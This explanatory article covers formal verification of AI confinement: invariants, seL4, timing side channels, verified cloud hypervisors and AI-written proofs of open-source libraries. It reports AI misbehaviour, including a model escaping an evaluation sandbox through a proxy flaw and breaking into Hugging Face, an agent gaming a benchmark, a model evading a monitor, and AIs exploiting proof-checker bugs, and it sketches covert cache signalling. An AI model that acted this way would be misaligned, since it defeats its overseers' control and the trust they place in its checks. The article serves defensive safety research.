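# Formal verification of limits on AI systems, in software, neural networks and chips

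## What a proof about a computer system establishes

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The specification is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must never do, and the proof holds in every case the specification covers. Researchers have used proofs to build secure systems for more than fifty years, mostly on small critical components such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

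People who work on AI safety want to use formal verification to show that an AI system cannot do certain things, whatever it may be trying to do. A capability limit is a bound that the hardware, the surrounding software or the design imposes regardless of the system's own choices. Examples are a rule that the system can reach the network only through one channel, a ban on changing its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and a cap on the computation a chip will perform in training.

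The usual alternative to proof is testing, which usually checks only a sample of cases. An engineer can test a program that adds two 8-bit numbers completely, since there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs, too many for any computer to test. Fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of automatically generated inputs, only enlarges the sample. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out that fuzzing gives assurance only if the deployed program never enters a state the fuzzer missed. They consider it vanishingly unlikely that any non-trivial program will meet this condition. A proof covers all the cases by reasoning about them in general, without running the program on each one.

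### A counter with a limit

Suppose a small program stands between an AI system and the internet and may let out at most 200 kilobytes in total. The program keeps a counter, c, of the kilobytes it has sent so far. When the AI system asks to send n kilobytes, the program checks whether c + n ≤ 200. If so, it sends the data and adds n to c. If not, it drops the request and leaves c unchanged.

A proof needs a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the program, chip or environment. The model here has two numbers, the counter c and the amount s that has actually left the machine. Both start at 0. A permitted step takes any whole number n ≥ 0 and adds it to both numbers if c + n ≤ 200. Otherwise both stay the same. The specification is that s ≤ 200 in every state the program can reach.

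The proof must cover infinitely many possible sequences of requests, so it uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. The invariant here is that the counter is accurate and within the limit: s = c and c ≤ 200. The proof is by induction over steps. The condition s ≤ 200 alone is too weak for this, because it allows the state c = 0, s = 200, in which a request for 1 kilobyte passes the check and raises s to 201. The program never reaches that state, and the condition s = c rules it out.

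- At the start, c and s are both 0, so s = c and c ≤ 200.
- Suppose the invariant holds and a request passes the check. The new values are c + n and s + n. They are equal because s = c, and the check ensures that c + n ≤ 200.
- Suppose the invariant holds and a request fails the check. Nothing changes, so it still holds.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of steps. Since s = c and c ≤ 200, it follows that s ≤ 200.

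Now run the program on a machine that stores c in eight bits. Such a register holds 0 to 255, and larger sums wrap around, so that 256 becomes 0. The AI system sends 150 kilobytes and asks to send another 150. The true sum is 300, the register shows 300 − 256 = 44, and 44 is below 200, so the request passes. Now 300 kilobytes have left the machine. The proof is as valid as before, because it was about whole numbers with no upper bound. The machine does not have those. (The repair is to check n ≤ 200 − c, which cannot wrap, and to redo the proof with eight-bit arithmetic in the model.)

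Even if the arithmetic is ideal, a second program could write to the memory that holds c. If it sets c to 0 after the AI system has sent its 200 kilobytes, the system can send another 200. The model contained no such step. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) lists the absence of such interference among the ordinary assumptions behind verified code. Faulty hardware can have the same effect. In a row-hammer attack, rapid repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Murray and van Oorschot observe that the attack does not refute a proof about a verified system, because the proof concerned a model in which a cell changes only when something writes to it.

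*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported a well-known earlier overflow in the binary search from Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bentley had proved the program correct and then tested it, but the bug went unnoticed for two decades. The program finds the middle of a list by computing (low + high) / 2, and on lists of about a billion entries the sum can exceed the largest 32-bit integer and turn negative. Bentley's proof was informal, but a proof checker would have accepted the same argument if it modeled integers as unbounded.

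### The model gap and the specification gap

Both failures of the counter come from a model gap, which is any difference between the formal model and the real system. A specification gap is any difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted. If the specification had been c ≤ 200, a program that transmits everything and never changes c would have met it. Even s ≤ 200 may not be what people wanted. If the goal was to keep secrets in, a limit of 200 kilobytes is too high, since a typical encryption key is 32 bytes.

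*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that more proof generally cannot close these gaps in an open, changing world. Reasoning inside a model cannot settle whether the model leaves out something important, because that depends on the world outside it. Adding detail produces a larger model, which may also leave something important out. As *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out, each added layer, such as the compiler or the chip, also lengthens the statement that a human must read and judge. Specifications are hard to complete too, because people often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, and so cannot write the full rule down in advance.

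Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions where what people want and the world the system operates in both have firm bounds. If people only want an 8-bit adder to output (x + y) mod 256 under fixed Boolean logic, both gaps close, but only for that property. The adder's timing, power use and behaviour at high temperatures would each need another specification and model.

AI systems already exploit gaps of both kinds, in settings that relied on a test suite or a sandbox rather than a proof. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to speed up a data store and raised its throughput sixfold by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation used a previously unknown flaw in a proxy to escape an environment that its operators assumed was isolated. It reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's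 production systems. A proof that assumed the environment was isolated would still have been valid despite the break-in.

The gaps also widen when AI writes the model and the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites a benchmark in which AI-written models of real software scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

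### Three families of tools

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, are programs in which a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Other procedures, called tactics, search for proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Proof assistants can handle almost any property that can be stated mathematically, including properties of infinitely many states. But someone has to find the invariant. For large systems, this has taken years of expert work, though AI is now shortening it.

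Model checkers enumerate the states of a formal model and test the specification in each, so no one needs to invent an invariant. The ideal counter has only 201 reachable states, so a model checker would finish at once. For the eight-bit version, it would return the sequence of two 150-kilobyte requests that violates the specification. But the number of states multiplies with each added variable, and two 32-bit variables already allow 2^64 combinations. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) used the model checker TLC to verify four invariants over the complete state graph of a payment system. The verdict also depended on a model of the system's environment, which had no comparable mechanical check.

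SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for values that make a formula true. To prove a property, one has the solver search for a violation. For the eight-bit counter, it would look for values c ≤ 200 and n ≤ 255 such that c + n exceeds 200 but (c + n) mod 256 does not. It would return an example such as c = 150, n = 150. With the repaired check, it would report that no such values exist, and that report is the proof. The documentation of SBV, a programming library that passes such formulas to solvers, shows it automatically finding the overflow in Bentley's midpoint formula. On harder formulas, a solver may run indefinitely without returning a result.

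A verifier of any family is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, even if it fails to approve some that meet it. A tool that tried only s ≤ 200 as an invariant would reject the ideal counter even though that program is correct, but the tool would still be sound. Every sound verifier must reject some correct programs, because no verifier can settle every question about every program.

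### What the guarantee rests on

The trusted computing base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the counter, it includes the processor, the memory, the operating system, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, and the proof checker.

In one test on real software, the bugs were in code that the proofs did not cover. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that decompression restores any compressed input under one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that a Claude agent then attacked the library with fuzzing tools. Over 105 million runs found no memory error in the verified code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A function there adds 24 to a requested size. If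 the request is close to 2^64, the sum overflows, as the counter did, and wraps around to about 23 bytes, into which the program then tries to read an enormous amount of data. The agent also crashed the library's archive parser, which nobody had verified.

The proof checker can also fail. In July 2026 someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) records that Lean's kernel accepted it, as did Nanoda, an independently written checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a kernel bug, since fixed, let a malicious program get any theorem approved. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

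Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) derived a contradiction from a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The derivation needed an option that adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Anyone who lists a proof's axioms in Lean can see whether the proof uses that option.

Computer Things mentions bugs in proof checkers only for completeness, describing them as far rarer than other failures. That seems fair for proofs by honest authors, but it is less reassuring if an AI system writes the proof of its own confinement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends running them through several independent kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them.

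### Where a limit can sit

A limit on an AI system can sit in the chip, in the software around the AI model, or in the AI model itself.

A proof about a chip might cover a circuit that counts operations and halts at a threshold. The formal model describes the circuit's logic gates and registers, which chip designers must specify exactly anyway. The model usually leaves out heat, voltage and physical tampering.

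The software that surrounds an AI system and limits it might be a kernel, a network filter or a program like the counter. Engineers can write such software for the purpose and keep it small. The proof also doesn't depend on a theory of how the AI system works. The counter proof holds for any whole number n, whatever the AI system's reason for choosing it. A theorem of this form still holds if the AI system becomes more capable, though a more capable system may be better at finding gaps that the theorem doesn't cover.

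A limit in the AI model itself would be a property of the trained network, for instance that no input in a given range leads to a certain output. The weights and the arithmetic are known exactly, so a formal model of it is easy to write. But a large network has billions of weights that nobody designed, and they have no evident structure from which to build an invariant.

### Why "cannot deceive" has no specification so far

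*Specifications Don't Exist*, by the commercial formal verification company Galois, lists features that successful specifications tend to share. These include simple mathematics, a clear boundary between what is inside and outside the system, and agreement between designers and users on what the system should do. Most software does not meet these conditions. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format and ended with a specification that matched neither existing PDF readers nor any agreed standard of correctness.

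The claim "It cannot send data except through this port" does well by these standards. Engineers can describe the machine as memory regions, ports and steps. The specification then covers any two runs that differ at the start only in the contents of the AI system's memory, and in which the same data passes through the port. It requires that everything outside the AI system be identical in both runs. If anything differs, information got out some other way. The kernel seL4 has a proof of a related confidentiality property, but Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, states that the proof does not cover timing channels. Timing is an example of a side channel, which leaks information through physical effects outside the formal model. The claim about the port therefore has a model gap, but engineers know what they are trying to prove.

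*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets out the standard philosophical account of deception, which defines it as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. A specification that rules out deception would need to represent mathematically the listener's beliefs, the truth of what is being discussed, and the AI system's intentions. There is no accepted definition of an AI system's intentions in terms of its weights and activations.

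Researchers struggle to label even single examples of model behaviour as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal something or a reflex that training happened to reinforce, and the behaviour alone does not show which. Smith and colleagues consider such claims about a model's beliefs and goals difficult to establish at best, and think there may be no fact that settles them for current language models. A proof would need more than the detectors they discuss, because it requires a definition of deception exact enough to cover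 every case.

One can specify a substitute for "it never deceives", such as "it never outputs a sentence that contradicts this database". This is precise, and it might be provable for a simple enough system. But the system could still deceive people by omission or by selecting true sentences misleadingly, and it could deceive them about anything that is not in the database.

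## seL4, a verified kernel, and the isolation of AI systems

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unlimited access to the hardware. Every other program gets its memory, processor time and devices through the kernel, so one mistake there can undo the separation between any two programs. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, most of them for device drivers, file systems and networking. A microkernel does much less. It gives each program its own region of memory, switches the processor between programs, and carries messages between them. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so a bug in one normally damages only what that program can reach.

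The microkernel seL4 controls access with tokens that it keeps in its own protected memory. Each token names one object, such as a page of memory or a message port, and lists what the holder may do with it. (The term for these tokens in the seL4 literature is "capabilities", which is unrelated to the abilities of an AI system.) To confine a program, an engineer starts it with tokens for its own memory and a single port. The program can't forge more tokens if the kernel's code is correct.

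### Three descriptions of one kernel

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) gave what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete general-purpose kernel is correct. They described the kernel at three levels of detail in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that each lower level agrees with the one above it.

The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how. It mostly uses simple mathematical objects such as sets and lists, but it represents numbers as finite machine words, so it includes the wrap-around that made the 200-kilobyte counter fail. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, ran real programs on it in a hardware simulator, and translated it automatically into Isabelle. The last description is the kernel itself,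 8,700 lines of C that the team wrote by hand for speed. To reason about this code, they needed a precise mathematical account of what C programs do, including how numbers are stored in memory as bytes.

The scheduler, which picks the program to run next, shows the difference between the levels. In the abstract specification, it may choose any program that is ready to run or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it must search the queues from the highest priority down, and programs in the same queue take turns. The C code implements this with linked lists and packed bits.

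The proof that two levels agree is called refinement. It needs a relation that matches abstract states with concrete ones. For example, a set of waiting programs matches a linked list of exactly those programs. Suppose an abstract state σ matches a concrete state s, and the concrete kernel can step from s to s′. The proof must show that the abstract specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. If this holds for every step, then by induction every run of the concrete kernel matches a run that the abstract specification allows. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. If no reachable abstract state has a certain defect, the C code never reaches a matching state with that defect either.

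The model also has to include the programs that run on the kernel. In the model, these programs can change anything they can access, in any way, at every step. The proof therefore covers harmless, buggy and malicious programs, including an AI system.

### Why 8,700 lines took 20 person-years

Around 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concern preserving invariants. Proving an invariant about one data structure means checking code throughout the kernel. For example, showing that the scheduler's list stays well formed requires a proof that no other pointer operation in the kernel can damage it. This work is a large part of why nobody has verified Linux in the same way.

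The team designed the kernel to keep these proofs manageable. It handles one event at a time and checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. Code outside the kernel decides how to allocate memory, and the kernel only has to carry out those decisions correctly. The programmers also avoided some common features of C, including goto statements and calls through function pointers. Klein and colleagues report that these constraints often improved the design, and that seL4's speed was comparable to that of similar unverified kernels.

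The proof took about 20 person-years. According to Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, about 11 of these went into work specific to seL4. Most of the remaining effort went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Lin gives the proof's length as about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. AI has since greatly reduced the effort such work takes, and has written proofs for open-source libraries and the Signal messaging protocol.

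### Integrity, confidentiality and the compiled binary

A kernel that matches its specification could still be insecure if the specification permits something it shouldn't. The seL4 researchers therefore also proved two security properties. The integrity theorem, from 2011, states that a program can change only what its tokens allow. The confidentiality theorem, from 2013, states that a program can learn about another program's data only through channels that the configuration permits.

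Proving confidentiality took extra work because refinement does not automatically preserve it. The abstract scheduler may pick any waiting program, so an implementation that picks program A when a secret bit is 0 and program B when it is 1 correctly refines the specification, but leaks the bit to anyone who can see which program ran. The researchers had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and give each group of programs a fixed turn on the processor.

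The 2009 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler, GCC, translated it correctly. In 2013 the researchers used a formal model of the processor to work out what the compiled binary's instructions compute, then used SMT solvers to check that this matches the C code. A bug in GCC no longer matters as long as this particular binary passes the check.

### What the proofs assume

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory must behave as the model says. Klein and colleagues tested the operations that clear the processor's caches, but did not prove them correct. The 2009 proof also covered only one processor core on one type of ARM chip. A version for x86, the architecture of most desktop computers, ran without a proof.
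- **Assembly code.** About 600 lines save and restore a program's registers and control the hardware directly. The 2009 theorems take these lines for granted.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines set the kernel up, and the theorems apply only after that. If the boot code gives an AI system a token for the wrong piece of memory, the kernel will correctly honour it.
- **Devices.** Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor. A compromised network card could overwrite the kernel, so engineers must disable this direct access, trust whatever controls the device, or confine it with a separate hardware unit.

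These assumptions belong to particular proofs, and later work can remove some of them, as the check of the binary did for the compiler.

### Leaks through timing

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that exploit the way fast processors run instructions early. When it is not yet settled which instructions come next, the processor predicts them and starts running them. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small memory that it can read much faster than main memory.

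Suppose a processor working ahead reads a secret byte with the value 83, uses it to fetch entry 83 of a 256-entry table, and then discards the work. An attacker who times a read of every entry finds that entry 83 comes back sooner than the rest, and so learns the byte. The attacker can repeat this to recover a whole password or key.

Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre made other programs leak their own secrets when the processor ran their instructions ahead of time, and it affected almost every fast processor then in use. A chip can match its official description and still be vulnerable to both attacks, because the description covers the results of instructions but not how long they take. The seL4 confidentiality theorem also leaves out timing, so these attacks can leak secrets without contradicting it.

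Operating systems countered Meltdown by removing almost all kernel memory from the address space of ordinary programs, and newer chips fix the flaw in hardware. Spectre has no single fix. Compilers insert barriers that stop the processor from working ahead at risky points, operating systems clear its stored branch predictions when they switch programs, and cloud providers can avoid placing two customers on the same core. These defenses slow the computer down, and researchers keep finding new variants. In 2025 a group at ETH Zurich used one called VMScape on AMD processors to read a hypervisor process's memory from inside a virtual machine, at about 32 bytes a second. At that rate, 500 gigabytes of model weights would take about 500 years to read, but an attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights needs only the key, which typically takes one second to read once the attacker has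 found it.

The seL4 group has proposed a more systematic defence, which it calls time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of any shared cache, resets the rest of the processor's hidden state at every switch, and makes each switch take the same time. Proving that this works would require a processor whose manual guarantees that a reset clears everything that affects timing, and ordinary processors don't come with that guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters more for confining an AI system than for protecting a careless program, because an AI system could signal on purpose. It could fill the cache to send a 1 and leave it alone to send a 0, and a cooperating program elsewhere on the machine could receive the signal by timing its own reads.

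### The HACMS aircraft

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The programme used a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, the attackers, known as a red team, easily took over the quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt the software. On the helicopter's mission computer, they used seL4 to separate critical functions from less trusted software, including a complete Linux system that ran a camera.

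DARPA gave the red team six weeks, design information that a real attacker would rarely have, and administrator control of the Linux partition. The team could crash that partition but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.

No proof covered all the software on either aircraft, and six weeks of failed attacks do not rule out a successful one. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) therefore overstates the result when it says the programme used proof to make the quadcopter's flight software "unbreakable". However, a small verified boundary did contain a large, unverified program, the camera software, after engineers handed that program to an opponent. This result is useful for AI because an AI agent could take the place of the camera software.

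### The software that an AI deployment depends on

An AI company's control over a deployed model depends on at least five pieces of ordinary software. Each has a property that one could state precisely enough to prove.

| Software | What it does | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Runs several virtual machines on one computer | No virtual machine can read or change another's memory or registers, except in regions that both have permission to share |
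| Access control | Decides which files, tools and accounts an AI agent may use | Every action that takes effect had a valid permission at that moment, and the agent cannot add to its own permissions |
| Weight storage | Holds the encrypted weights and their key | The key reaches only approved software, and no sequence of requests returns the weights |
| Outbound network path | Carries all traffic that leaves the system | Data go only to listed destinations and never exceed a total limit |
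| Shutdown path | Stops the AI system on an operator's order | Within a fixed time after the order, the AI system runs no further instruction, whatever it did beforehand |

The shutdown property differs from the rest because it sets a deadline. The original seL4 proof shows that every kernel operation finishes, but not how soon. Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by having a timer cut the power unless an operator has renewed permission recently, for example in the last ten seconds. They then need to prove that the machine never has power after its permission expires, which they can express as an invariant. This proof depends on the timer circuit and doesn't cover copies of the model running on other machines.

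The hypervisor comes first because the others depend on it. If an AI system can write to any memory on the machine, it can reset the network filter's counter or grant itself permissions. But a correct hypervisor is not enough. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through a flaw in a proxy on the outbound network path. A verified hypervisor would still have passed the traffic along, as it was designed to. Even if all five properties hold, an agent that is allowed to send email can use it to send persuasive lies.

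Security specialists give this kind of proof a moderately high priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people through an expert workshop and interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. The resulting July agenda ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, with unauthorised exfiltration (getting data out) as the example of what to prevent. Three higher-ranked priorities concern software or hardware for the same tasks: permission frameworks for AI agents (third), hardware that protects weights and data while in use (fourth), and a tamper-resistant module for weights (eighth).

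Formal verification did not make the top six for cost-effectiveness, and a shared library of security resources came first. The cost of past proofs may explain this. If so, cheaper AI-written proofs should raise its rank. Gekker and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest: one of them co-founded Watertight AI, a company whose products fit the recommendation on formal verification. However, the outside experts determined the rankings, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

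### Verified isolation in commercial clouds

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a proof for part of its hypervisor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the system to programming-language researchers in December 2025, and AWS has since made it available on all its servers with Graviton5 processors. AWS calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

Amazon set out to verify only one small component of its hypervisor. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that engineers wrote this component in the language Rust and moved into it all the code that touches a customer's memory, registers or devices. The rest of the hypervisor can't reach customers' data directly and has to go through this component. An error in the larger part may crash a virtual machine but should not expose the machine's contents.

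In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues had divided KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, in the same way. They split KVM into a small core and a set of untrusted services, then proved security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. Their proof also covers several processors running at once, which Klein and colleagues had left for future work.

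AWS proved that the Nitro Isolation Engine's verified operations meet their specification and cause no runtime or memory errors, and that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (PLDI 2026) describes how the team used Isabelle to prove both correctness and isolation. The model and proof total 330,000 lines, according to Amazon figures reported in oracore.dev's *Nitro’s split kernel turns isolation into math*. Amazon also uses Verus on key components. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) presents Verus as a tool that automatically checks Rust code against its specification.

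AWS has so far proved less than the phrase "formally verified hypervisor" suggests. According to Saidi, the verification covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS plans to extend it to all the engine's major components that affect security, which implies that some still lack a proof. The guarantee also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Even a correct processor can leak data through timing, as Spectre showed. AWS says it will let third parties inspect the code and proofs, and they could then judge whether the specification captures what customers mean by isolation.

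Engineers can also strengthen isolation without a new proof. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes an AWS product that gives each small group of programs its own lightweight virtual machine and kernel. An optional mode releases encryption keys only after remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware identifying the software it has loaded. This is close to the property listed in the table for weight storage. The sandboxes lose half the computing power on processors that run two threads per core, probably because they leave the second thread idle to prevent an unrelated program from sharing the core.

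These sandboxes can't give a program direct access to a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The Nitro engine has a similar limit for AI, since Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor. Both could confine the programs through which an agent acts, such as a browser or a code interpreter, while the model runs elsewhere. On the GPU, one serving program often handles queries from many customers together, and a hypervisor can't separate customers who share a program.

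The Keystone project aims to build serving software with machine-checked guarantees. The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research agency, funds the project. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) names two dangers that motivate it: attacks that shut the service down, and failures of isolation between customers whose queries share a GPU. The programme asks its teams to rely heavily on AI for the proofs, on the grounds that a proof checker removes the need to trust the AI.

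RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the idea to a whole data centre. The design makes every component as minimal as its purpose allows and uses formal methods for those that need the highest assurance. RAND considers the technology ready for use. But the data centre would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

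## AI-written proofs for open-source libraries and the Signal protocol

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, and the need for that much effort long restricted formal verification to a few small programs. In the autumn of 2026, two groups published machine-checked proofs, written by AI agents, about widely used software. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. Google DeepMind worked on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Software that confines an AI system depends on this kind of code to read files, unpack data and encrypt traffic.

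### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Few open-source projects have a formal specification, but many have fuzz tests, which Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs continuously. Each test has a harness, a short program that accepts any string of bytes, passes it to the library and exits. The fuzzer records any input that makes the harness crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved that the same harnesses do not crash on any input up to a size limit.

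Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the conversion works. A compiler first combines the library and its harness into one executable program for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. For C and C++ code, the compiler also inserts checks called sanitizers. These stop the program when it touches memory it has no right to use, so an error that would otherwise corrupt data silently becomes a crash. A tool then combines the executable with formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates this theorem:

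> For every input smaller than 64 MB, and for every operating-system response and memory layout that the model allows, the program exits normally.

Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand. A normal exit rules out memory errors, failed assertions and endless loops.

Many harnesses also test for errors other than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and deliberately crash if the final output differs from the original input. A proof that this harness never crashes also proves that decompression recovers the original data.

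Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project covered 239 harnesses, or entry points, across the 123 libraries.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

A proof about a compiled program holds regardless of what the compiler did to the source code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers verifying compiled programs a good way to shrink the trusted computing base, since compilers have many bugs. It also requires fewer formal models. A proof about source code needs a model of its programming language, but programs in C, C++ and Rust all compile to the same machine instructions, so one model of the processor covers them all.

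This advantage applies only to the binary in the theorem. Most servers and phones have x86 or ARM processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version of a library would not rule out a compiler bug that affects only the x86 version.

Proofs about machine code are also long. Compiled code lacks the source's variable names and data structures, so the proof has to be written in terms of registers and memory addresses. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, roughly 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Most of these proofs show only that a program does not crash, whereas Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel does everything its specification requires.

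The length of the proofs costs money, but it does not burden human reviewers, because the Rocq kernel checks every line. To reduce the cost, Lim and colleagues suggest extending the approach to use fewer tokens (the units of text that an AI model processes) for each proof and to reuse proofs when several libraries share a component.

### When a proof gets stuck on a bug

Suppose a library reads a number n from the first byte of its input and copies the next n bytes into a 64-byte buffer. To prove that the copy is always safe, Claude must show that n ≤ 64. But a byte can hold any value up to 255, so an input with n = 200 would overflow the buffer. The theorem that the copy is always safe is therefore false and has no proof.

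In such a case Claude patches the library, for instance by making it reject any n above 64. The tool then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves it.

An easier way to get a provable theorem is to make the library return immediately on every input, which would stop it from ever crashing but make it useless. To discourage such tricks, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. In the example, Claude could earn the credit by proving that the patched library behaves exactly as before whenever n ≤ 64, which it could not prove for a library that does nothing.

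Claude also could not cheat by weakening the theorem, because the tool generated it mechanically from the program. This is a useful precedent for letting an AI system write proofs about its own confinement. The system can write the proof because a kernel checks it, but people or trusted tools should control the specification and examine every change to the program.

The project uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to generate. OpenNET cites a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, as an example. Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem covers only the patched version, so anyone running the original is still exposed to the bug.

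### What the 239 proofs leave out

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the results as bounded. The 64 MB limit is the easiest bound to change because it is a setting in the specification, but raising it means redoing the proof. The models cover only single-threaded programs, so the proofs do not address errors that arise when two threads change the same data at once. The guarantee also depends on the models of RISC-V and Linux being accurate. Outsiders can check only part of the work, since Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the libraries.

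Their main criticism is that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library. They illustrate this with a small library written for the purpose, whose three functions open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total size of the stream. If a program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes, nothing goes wrong. If it then requests another 40, the check passes because 40 is less than 64, and the function copies all 40 bytes although only 24 remain, reading 16 bytes beyond the end.

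A typical harness for this library opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The theorem about that harness can be proved, but any ordinary program that reads twice will trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues then measured what share of each real library's available functions a harness calls. The average across 29 of the libraries with public proofs was 22.1%, with 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for the JSON parser cJSON. These percentages somewhat overstate the problem, because one call to a parser can run a large part of a library's code, and developers tend to aim fuzz tests at the functions that handle untrusted data.

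How much these proofs help confine an AI system depends on what the system controls. If it can only supply a file for a trusted program to open, a proof that the function reading the file cannot crash is close to what the defender needs. But an AI agent that writes and runs its own code can call the library's functions in any order, with any arguments, and the existing theorems cover very little of that behavior.

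As a remedy, Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness", which treats its input as a list of instructions. In their example, the harness reads two bytes at a time. The first byte selects opening, reading or closing, and the second sets the size of the request. The harness skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. Every possible input therefore corresponds to some legitimate program, and a proof for all inputs covers all legitimate programs. AI agents wrote harnesses for the 29 libraries, and on average these call 89.3% of the functions. Ordinary testing with the harnesses has already found new bugs.

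Proving that these harnesses never crash will be harder than proving it for a fixed sequence of calls, which always starts from a fresh state and can be followed step by step. A verification harness can make any number of calls, so the proof needs an invariant that holds between them. For the small library, part of the invariant must be that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. The faulty function breaks this invariant, so trying to prove it would expose the bug. The invariants for real libraries involve complex structures in memory. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as a challenge for others to prove.

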